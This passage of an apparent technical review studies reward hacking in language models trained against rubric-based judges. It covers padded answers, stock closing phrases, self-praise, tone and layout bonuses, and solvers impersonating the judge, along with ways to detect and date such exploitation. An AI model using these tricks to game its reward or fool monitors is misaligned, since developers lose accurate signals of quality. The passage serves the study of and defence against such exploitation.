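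On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel chose a winner both with the rubric and without it. The trained policy won 304 of these with the rubric but lost them without it, and the reverse happened on only eight. Because the same models gave both sets of verdicts, a difference in leniency between judges cannot explain the reversal.

Without the rubric, the panel also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

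| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy had learned to write longer answers that covered more and contained more mistakes. The fall in its factual correctness score doesn't necessarily mean that a larger proportion of its claims were false, because the grading instructions based that score on the number of false claims. An answer with three times as many claims and the same proportion of errors would score lower, and its readers would still have more mistakes to deal with. The team's other data suggest that this happened. When a policy met more of the criteria for including content, its answers to the same prompt tended to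 contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

The self-internalisation gap did not reflect this decline. It kept closing until the end of the run, as expected, because it measures how well the policy follows the rubric and does not cover what the rubric omits.

A separate comparison of all four runs gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. In medicine, the overall score without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Replacing the weak judge avoided about 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. Much of the remaining decline may come from gaps in the rubric or from the strong judge's errors.

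### What a rubric finds easy to ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. A presence-based criterion gives credit for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion gives credit for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. Among 12,956 medical criteria, presence-based ones made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%.

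During the strong-judge medical run, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives an example from medical coding, where answers assign standard codes to a patient's diagnoses. One answer lists the code for an external cause as the principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. It still meets all four of the rubric's criteria, because the rubric requires only that the code appear.

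Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence that the imbalance made answers worse, since they show that longer answers met more presence-based criteria. They note that the effects were smaller on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance cannot explain why its answers there lost less quality. A simpler explanation is that those answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length during training, compared with 2.8 times on the original medical prompts.

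In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the reward. They trained the same starting model on medical prompts and rubrics from the same dataset, but with a different training judge. GPT-5.4 then measured how much of each rubric the answers covered. It also compared the answers with the starting model's, without using the rubric.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Wins against the starting model | Answer length, characters |
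|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two criteria added, against padding and errors | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Precision here is the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. A sentence is necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the rubric and doesn't merely repeat another. The final reward is the harmonic mean of precision P and coverage R, 2PR/(P + R). An answer with 90% coverage and 10% precision gets a reward of only 18%, so a policy gains little by padding an answer until it covers everything in the rubric.

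This is much better evidence that the reward's structure caused the damage, and it shows that adding a criterion against padding may not be enough. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per prompt, and with that many, a policy can fail one criterion and make up the points on others. However, part of the 68.0% win rate may be due to the evaluator's instructions, which also required GPT-5.4 to score conciseness.

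### When the points add up badly

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. In an ordinary weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the most important decision by meeting several easy criteria. One trained policy wrote a reply of about 10,900 characters to a message that a baby had a fever. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the advice to get medical help.

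The study trained Qwen3-4B with three seeds per reward. With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage of HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The team then kept the wording of the training criteria but sorted them into groups and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. When the judge instead read the whole list and gave one overall score, the result on the physicians' criteria was 36.7. Cutting answer length by 42% left that result at 27.1, so length alone did not cause the drop.

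Adding up the points differently therefore helped, but most of the loss remained. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. Missing criteria could explain some of the remaining loss in both subjects.

The study also includes a test that developers can run on a rubric before training. The team edited 300 of the untrained model's medical answers and measured how each edit changed the reward. Paraphrasing raised the reward by about 1 point, which is a rough measure of the noise. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Such a rubric is likely to encourage padding, whichever judge applies it.

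### Rubric-free grading in practice

A benchmark suite for a policy trained on rubrics should include at least one comparison without a rubric. Another rubric-based benchmark is not a substitute, even if experts wrote it. In the strong-judge medical run, the HealthBench score rose by about 10 points. But when the panel compared answers to HealthBench prompts without the rubric, most of its members preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts where both methods produced a winner.

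The extra comparison helps to identify the cause:

| Training judge with rubric | Outside judges with rubric | Outside judges without rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score stays flat or falls | No improvement | Judge errors, possibly with gaps in the rubric too |
| Score rises | Score rises | Answers get worse | Gaps in the rubric, or easy criteria outweighing important ones |
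| Score rises | Score rises | Answers improve | Real improvement, or errors that all the judges share |

Removing the rubric makes the result depend more on the judge's own preferences. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the untrained model with the policy trained on a weighted sum. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs they decided. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so an evaluator using either judge alone would have been confident of the answer.

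The grading instructions matter just as much. Ryu and colleagues trained one policy with precision criteria written in advance for each prompt. It beat the starting model on 20.7% of prompts under the grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, and on 88.6% under another set. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the policy trained with the standard rubric reward performed under the second set, so its 3.1% win rate may also depend heavily on the instructions.

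It therefore makes sense to use at least two judges from different developers and two sets of instructions, only one of which mentions length. Each judge should see every pair of answers in both orders. The evaluator should compare the latest checkpoint with both the starting model and an earlier trained checkpoint, to catch a decline late in training. Human readers should also grade some pairs, because Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against experts only on individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall.

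If answers get worse only when graded without the rubric, reading the ones that score highest with it can show what it missed. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's top-scoring answer to each prompt with a strong reference answer. If the policy's answer exploits a loophole, a judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the exploit. An answer that violates an added criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others.

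The rubric can also be wrong. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* describes a finance task whose rubric used an outdated tax rate and penalised an answer for giving the current one. A stronger judge would apply the outdated rate more consistently.

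## Ruling out other causes of a benchmark change

A benchmark score can change during training even if the judge is accurate and the rubric is complete. An out-of-domain score may fall because the policy lost a skill it wasn't practising, or because its answers no longer fit within the token limit. A score may rise because the policy learned to put its answers where the scoring program extracts them. Sampling error, longer answers and sharpening can also move scores, so an evaluator should check those first. The evaluator can test some of the remaining explanations using only the saved answers, but others require new training runs.

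### Forgetting

Training on one task changes weights that the policy also uses for other tasks, so its other skills can get worse, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even with a perfect reward, but it is often mild under reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, with a reward for each correct answer, then tested them on other tasks, including maths and safety. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost at most 3.4 points on average across those other tasks after GRPO, compared with 5.6 to 38.5 points after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. The team's experiments suggest that GRPO does less damage mainly because it trains on the policy's own answers.

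Training on several tasks in sequence can do more damage. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers questions about images, on five tasks one after another. Its average on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1. Its score on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 47.6, while its score on the maths benchmark MathVista rose from 56.9 to 65.1. The rewards came from answer keys and a penalty for very short answers, so errors by a learned judge cannot explain the falls.

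If forgetting depended only on how far the policy had moved, an evaluator could predict it from KL distance. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a quadratic function of KL distance explained 96% of the variance in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71% for language models. They measured the distance on prompts from the new task, averaging over the starting model's answers rather than the current policy's.

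Other results show a less consistent relationship between KL distance and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. One of their Llama policies, trained with GRPO on arithmetic, reached a KL distance of 70.6 without losing anything on the other tasks, while a fine-tuned Qwen model lost 14 points at a distance of 3.0. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared several ways of teaching models new facts. Greater KL distance correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation used only six data points.

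The choice of prompts may explain some of this. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a task scored between 0 and 1,

loss on the old task ≤ √(KL/2)

where the KL distance is between the old and new policies' whole answers to prompts from the old task. At 0.02 nats, the policy can have lost at most 10 points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, so the formula no longer rules anything out. It doesn't apply to distances measured on the new task's prompts, where a policy could stay close to its start while changing a great deal elsewhere.

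A control run rewarded using an answer key is a better test for forgetting than KL distance alone. If the control and the judge-rewarded run move similar KL distances and lose similar amounts on the same benchmarks far from the training task, ordinary forgetting is the likely cause. If only the judge-rewarded run loses a lot, its reward probably contributed.

### Trade-offs between aims

A policy may also keep a skill but use it less because the reward favours something else. Scores for the favoured behaviour then rise while scores for the neglected skill fall. This may be why Olmo 3.1's AlpacaEval score fell while its instruction-following scores rose.

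The simplest test is to ask for the neglected quality in the prompt. If a policy trained to write briefly recovers its score when the user asks for detail, training has changed its default style but not removed the skill. If the score stays low, forgetting is more likely.

A fall like this doesn't prove that the two aims conflict. In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school maths problems, one reward depended only on whether the model put its answer inside tags. After 100 steps, the share of answers with tags had risen from 0.438 to 1.000, but accuracy had dropped from 0.228 to 0.025. When the reward depended only on finding the correct number somewhere in the response, accuracy rose and the share with tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A reward that gave 70% of the weight to accuracy and 30% to tags improved both, raising accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325 and the share with tags from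 0.390 to 0.838. Each reward used one seed and 100 training problems, so the exact figures could easily differ in another run.

### Truncated and misread answers

An answer that reaches the token limit before stating its result usually counts as wrong. A policy that starts writing longer answers can therefore lose points without getting worse at the task. The losses should be largest on benchmarks that need long answers, such as competition maths, and small on short factual questions.

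Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 55% while the share of truncated answers rises from 2% to 15%. If the policy had finished every answer, the earlier checkpoint could have scored anywhere from 60% to 62% and the later one anywhere from 55% to 70%, so the later checkpoint may well be better. Accuracy among finished answers rises from 61% to 65%, but that doesn't prove an improvement, because the hardest problems tend to produce the longest answers. To find out which checkpoint is better, the evaluator has to generate the answers again with a higher length limit.

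The scoring program can also misread a complete answer. *Checking the Checkers* audited four configurations of common maths checkers, using rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

These errors matter most when training changes the format, because their rate can then differ between checkpoints. In the run that rewarded only accuracy, a program that read only tagged answers would have recorded a collapse, even though the model was getting more problems right. The evaluator can score the saved answers with both a strict and a lenient program, as Wang did, then read a sample of the answers on which the programs disagree. If the fall appears only under the strict program, the format is the likely cause. The lenient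 program needs checking too, because it may mark a wrong solution correct if the right number appears in the working.

### Better formatting

Formatting can also raise a score. On an answer-checked benchmark,

score = share of answers the program can read × accuracy of those answers

If the program can read 70% of the answers and 60% of those are correct, the score is 42%. If training raises the readable share to 95% and 60% of the readable answers are still correct, the score becomes 57%. The model gains 15 points without getting better at the task. This can happen on every benchmark that expects the same format, which would look like a broad improvement.

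A format-only control run uses the same data and training budget but rewards only the required layout, so it measures how much of a gain could come from learning that layout. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes one. The team trained models to predict what an environment would show after each action, then tested whether this helped them complete text-based household tasks in ALFWorld and simulated customer service tasks in τ²-Bench. The full reward compared each prediction with what actually happened, using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. The team also tried a language-model judge in place of the embedding model.

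| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Format-only reward | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Full reward | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Judge, pass or fail | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge, partial credit | 3.6 | 33.7 |

The format-only reward produced about 11% of the full gain on ALFWorld and 4% on τ²-Bench, and both gains could be due to chance. Formatting and exposure to the data therefore explain little of the improvement.

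On ALFWorld, the model trained with the pass-or-fail judge beat the untrained model by 1.5 points but did no better than the format-only control, so there is no evidence that the judge's assessment of the content helped. When the judge gave partial credit, the trained model scored well below the untrained one. The team found that the judges sometimes rewarded answers that exploited them.

A control run can lose accuracy even with a low format reward. The tag-only run above lost so much that subtracting its result from another run's gain would make little sense. An evaluator should compare both runs with the untrained model and check how often the program could read each one's answers.

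For judge-graded benchmarks, the evaluator can have another model rewrite answers from both checkpoints in the same plain style, without changing their content, and then have the judge grade them again. A second scoring program won't help because these benchmarks have no fixed answer to extract. *Checking the Checkers* cites a policy trained against a model that graded its reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

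### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. The model started at about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
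| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

Most of these gains appeared within 50 steps, though the random reward took longer. Training with correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than training with the random reward. A developer who had trained only with correct answers could have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to learning from them.

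The effect depended strongly on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from most of the uninformative rewards, but Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against testing a training method only on Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they also report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt without any training, so the model evidently already had much of the ability.

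The team's explanation is based on GRPO's limit on each update. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel. But once the probability has moved by more than, say, 20% since the policy generated the answers, GRPO discards pushes that would move it further, leaving only those that move it back. A token that starts at 85% can never reach the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take it to 102%, but it can fall past the lower limit and then receive only upward pushes. On average, tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely.

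One likely habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python-like code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. At those accuracies, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, so this habit alone explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

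*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) disputes the role of the update limit. It argues that stronger models gain from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce.

*Spurious Rewards* recommends a random-reward control, which evaluators can use without resolving this dispute. For a learned judge, they can shuffle its scores among the answers to each prompt, so that the policy trains on the same mix of scores but the scores no longer indicate which answers the judge preferred. If the benchmark rises as much with shuffled scores as with the original ones, the judge's preferences probably did not cause the gain.

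### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or answers were in the model's training data. Memorised answers should help the starting and final checkpoints about equally, unless reinforcement learning makes those answers easier to retrieve.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that memorization explains most of the gains from random and wrong rewards. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could complete it.

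| Model and benchmark | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (newer) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (newer) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. To test whether contamination caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse quickly.

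Results from *Spurious Rewards* fit this account. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. These differences are uncertain because each edition has only 30 questions. The prompt format also matters. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template made Qwen's models perform much worse before reinforcement learning, and that much of the apparent gain from training restored Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the level it could already reach without the template. An evaluator should therefore test the starting model with several reasonable prompts.

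Besides being new, the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers and testing calculation more than mathematical reasoning, so the missing gain may have causes other than the lack of contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards can help on synthetic problems too. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from just before and just after the start of a training stage with more curated, task-focused data. Both checkpoints received the same saved answers and the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

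In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths problems in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23% in any evaluation. The random-token prompts contained no problems to learn from, so the gain must have come from making existing abilities easier to use. The best run exaggerates the usual effect, and results varied widely between seeds, so a single random-reward run is a poor control.

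Contamination is a serious problem for Qwen on MATH-500, but it doesn't explain every gain from uninformative rewards. The most useful test uses new problems that match the old ones in skill, format and difficulty. If the gain appears only on the old problems, contamination is the likely cause. If it appears on both, the evaluator still needs a random-reward control to find out whether the reward mattered.

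### Which test to use

A grid of benchmark scores cannot distinguish all of these causes, even with many checkpoints. Forgetting, a trade-off and the side effects of judge exploitation can all produce the same pattern, in which scores rise on the trained task and gradually fall elsewhere. Truncation can look like forgetting if it mostly affects reasoning benchmarks. Better formatting can look like a broad gain in skill, and so can existing abilities brought out by an uninformative reward. The grid can reveal contamination only if it includes both old and new problems for the same skill.

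Several causes may also operate in the same run. It makes sense to start with the saved answers, since counting the truncated ones and scoring the whole set with a second program takes very little compute. Testing with new problems, other prompts or a higher token limit requires more answers but no more training. Control runs take the most compute and are worth keeping for changes that the other tests leave unexplained.

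| Cause | Pattern across benchmarks | Likely pattern over training | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Unpractised skills fall | Grows as the policy moves further | Answer-key control at a similar KL distance |
| Trade-off between aims | One aim rises while another falls | Both change over the same steps | Ask for the neglected aim, or reward both |
| Truncated answers | Tasks with long answers fall | Follows the share of truncated answers | Generate answers with a higher limit |
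| Misread format | Scores fall only under strict scoring programs | Follows the change in format | Rescore saved answers and read the disagreements |
| Better formatting | Benchmarks that expect the same format rise | Early rise, then flat | Rescoring and a format-only control |
| Contamination | Old public benchmarks rise; matched new ones don't | Often an early rise | New problems of the same kind |
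| Release of existing abilities | Gains depend strongly on the starting model | Often early, but varies between seeds | Random-reward control with several seeds |

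## Dating the start of over-optimisation and choosing a checkpoint

A developer who has ruled out other causes and concluded that a policy is exploiting its judge still has to decide which checkpoint to keep. That decision depends on the onset, which is the step from which exploitation is visible by a stated rule, and the peak, which is the step at which true quality is highest. Over-optimisation begins at the peak, but judge exploitation can begin much earlier, so the onset is a warning but not enough reason to stop training.

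### A judge with a known flaw

Dating the onset is difficult in an ordinary run because nobody observes true quality and the judge has many biases, which act at the same time. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems with CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), which adds a single known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b

A judge applies the rubric and gives each answer a clean score from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if it finds a particular feature in the answer and to 0 otherwise. Training uses only the total, but the team records both parts. The clean score is a stand-in for true quality and differed from two authors' grades by 0.095 on average.

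The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and, separately, on health prompts from HealthBench. Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words or phrases (such as a closing "feel free to ask"), a warm tone, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. That made eight runs. The rule for dating the onset has five steps:

1. Calculate the reward gap G(t), which is the average difference between the proxy score and the clean score at step t.
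2. Take the answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99 and calculate M(t), the percentage in which a text-matching program finds the rewarded feature. Skip M(t) if there are fewer than 20 such answers.
3. Smooth both measures by averaging each step with the two before it and the two after it.
4. Find the first step at which both smoothed measures reach their thresholds. Repeat this for all 12 combinations of a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and a prevalence of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%.
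5. Take the most frequent of the 12 resulting steps as the onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie. Report the earliest and latest as a range.

The two scores differ only by the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 between them means that 20% of the answers earned it. Any errors by the clean judge cancel out. M(t) detects a trick early because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49, instead of 0.99, to enter the high-scoring group. Neither measure requires the clean score to fall, so the rule dates the start of judge exploitation, not of over-optimisation.

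| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

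In five of the six runs, the onset is the earliest of the 12 candidates. The tie-break could explain this, because if the gap is always the last measure to reach its threshold, the 12 candidates form three groups of four and the rule picks the earliest group. The range is therefore more informative than the single step, especially for the fixed layout, where the loosest and strictest thresholds place the onset 142 steps apart.

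The other two runs, with a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench, showed no exploitation. Their judges offered the same bonus, so a run without an onset doesn't prove that its judge is sound. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in time, and that it might have found them in longer runs.

### Why some tricks appear early

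The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any onset. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in a weaker answer. If 30% of good answers and 20% of weaker ones have the feature, the ratio is (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or about 1.7.

Features with higher ratios generally appeared earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between ratio and onset across the six runs. This is probably because GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a habit that often accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them. Self-praise mostly appeared in weaker answers, so the clean part of the reward discouraged it.

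There were only six runs, and the ratios are noisy. For the fixed layout, for example, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. Differences among the four higher ratios therefore mean little, but the gap between those four and the ratios for the two self-praise runs is more convincing. A developer also has to suspect a particular feature before they can calculate the ratio.

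The team repeated two of the runs with different bonuses. On HealthBench, the rewarded phrases reached 20% prevalence at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0, so the policy exploited the larger error sooner. The fixed layout reached 20% at about step 170 with either bonus, but its dated onset was earlier with the larger bonus (step 262 instead of step 316). The dating rule could cause this shift, because fewer answers with the layout can produce the same gap when the bonus is larger. Onsets from two runs are therefore comparable only if the same gap reflects the same amount of exploitation in both.

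### What the benchmarks showed

Wang and colleagues also trained a control on each set of prompts, using only the clean score as the reward. The in-domain benchmark below is IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others.

| Training | In-domain | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 (IFBench), 42.8 (HealthBench) | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct, control | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
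| VerInstruct, particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, control | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench, particular phrases | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

All six exploiting policies scored below their control on the in-domain benchmark, by 3.0 to 11.3 points, but three of them scored above their control on Arena-Hard. The VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself had the worst IFBench score and the best Arena-Hard score in its group. Most of the Arena-Hard differences are small enough to be chance, which makes the benchmark even less useful for detecting exploitation.

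Two of the HealthBench policies still scored higher than the untrained model, by 1.6 and 0.4 points. Without the control, a developer would have recorded these differences as gains and probably not looked for the start of over-optimisation.

### Finding the onset from training logs

An ordinary run has no clean score, so the team built an AI agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, to find the onset without one. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores from each step. It compares early and late answers, proposes a trick that could explain the difference, measures how common the trick is at several steps, and then searches more closely where it becomes more common.

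Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent missed the six onsets by a total of 120 steps, or 20 on average. The fixed-layout run accounts for 82 of those steps, though the agent's date for that run still fell inside the range. Measured from the nearest end of each range, its errors totalled only 11 steps. The same model working in Claude Code, a general coding tool, was off by a total of 198 steps, so the search method helped. The better of two simpler monitors looked at three answers from each of 16 steps, one step at a time, and found no exploitation in three of the six runs. An ending such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless unless the reader notices that nearly all the answers have it.

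In a development run, another version of the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the trick but dated its start to step 631 instead of step 116. People can easily make the same mistake if they read only the latest answers.

These results probably overstate the agent's ability. Each run contained one conspicuous trick that a text-matching program could find, and the team tested the agent only on runs with exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

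### Why an onset does not carry over to the next run

Dating the onset in one run would be very useful if later runs could stop before that point. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested how predictable onsets are across 325 runs in which small models learned to program. The models could earn full reward by cheating, for example by writing their own easy tests. The paper defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheated, a much stricter rule than CHERRL's.

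Even with an unchanged recipe, the onset varied between runs. The median onset of five runs predicted the median of five more with an average error of about 24%. Generating more answers per prompt or starting with easy problems could make the onset earlier. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model reduced the prediction error to about 11%, and the prompt orders the team chose with it delayed the onset by 97% on average. These runs involved cheating on tests rather than exploiting a learned judge, but there is little reason to expect judge exploitation to be more predictable. A developer who changes the recipe should date the onset again.

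### Alarms based on KL distance and correlation

KL distance can be tracked without labels, but it would have given no useful warning of over-optimisation in a run that Sahoo and Shenk (2026) describe in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The reward was a fixed formula, but a learned judge could easily reward the same features.

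| Step | Logged KL distance | Proxy score | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 while the KL distance stayed tiny. That fall is only about two standard errors, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 0.072 after all 476 steps, so the decline was real.

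The logged distances are probably averages per token. If they covered whole answers, the bound Luo and colleagues proved would limit the loss between steps 15 and 45 to about 8 points, half the loss in the table. Over a 140-token answer, 0.0073 nats per token comes to roughly 1 nat, which is small compared with the 20 nats at the peak of the example curve in the first section. A limit on KL distance alone would have needed to be extremely tight to catch this loss.

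Counting the answers with a valid final line would have been a much simpler check, and it would have worked. The reward favoured long answers, which grew until they filled the 256-token limit and left no room for the required final line. On the larger test set, the share of answers with a valid final line fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between the proxy score and correctness over the latest 128 answers. This correlation should be high while a run is healthy and drop when the policy starts exploiting the reward. It stayed near zero throughout, which showed that the reward had little to do with correctness, so it could not be used to date the start of exploitation. With 128 answers, a correlation near zero varies by about 0.09 by chance, so a small change would have been undetectable.

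Another measure was calibrated on the first tenth of the run, on the assumption that the proxy score and true quality moved together during that period. But accuracy fell by a third in those steps. An alarm calibrated on the start of a run can therefore miss exploitation that begins early.

Alarms can still help in choosing when to stop. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a run that was stopped when a detector found reward hacking had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than one with a KL penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalisation gap is another candidate signal, since it peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak.

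### Making the choice matter less

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, stress that nobody can identify the best stopping point without true labels. They looked for a training method that would keep the policy near its peak for longer, so that the exact stopping point mattered less.

They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary runs, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate runs, the same policy also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. In both cases, the team used answer keys to measure accuracy but not to set rewards.

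In the ordinary runs, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness. Under debate, the verdicts stayed related to correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% under debate, 72.6% in the ordinary runs and 77.3% in a run rewarded with the answer key.

Slower training may account for part of the debate runs' stability. These runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver probably changed less per step. Comparing the runs at equal KL distance would help separate the effect of slower training from that of debate. The higher peak is harder to explain by slower training. Debate also needed a strict word limit, because without one the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

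Reading a few answers would have exposed the problem in the ordinary runs. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

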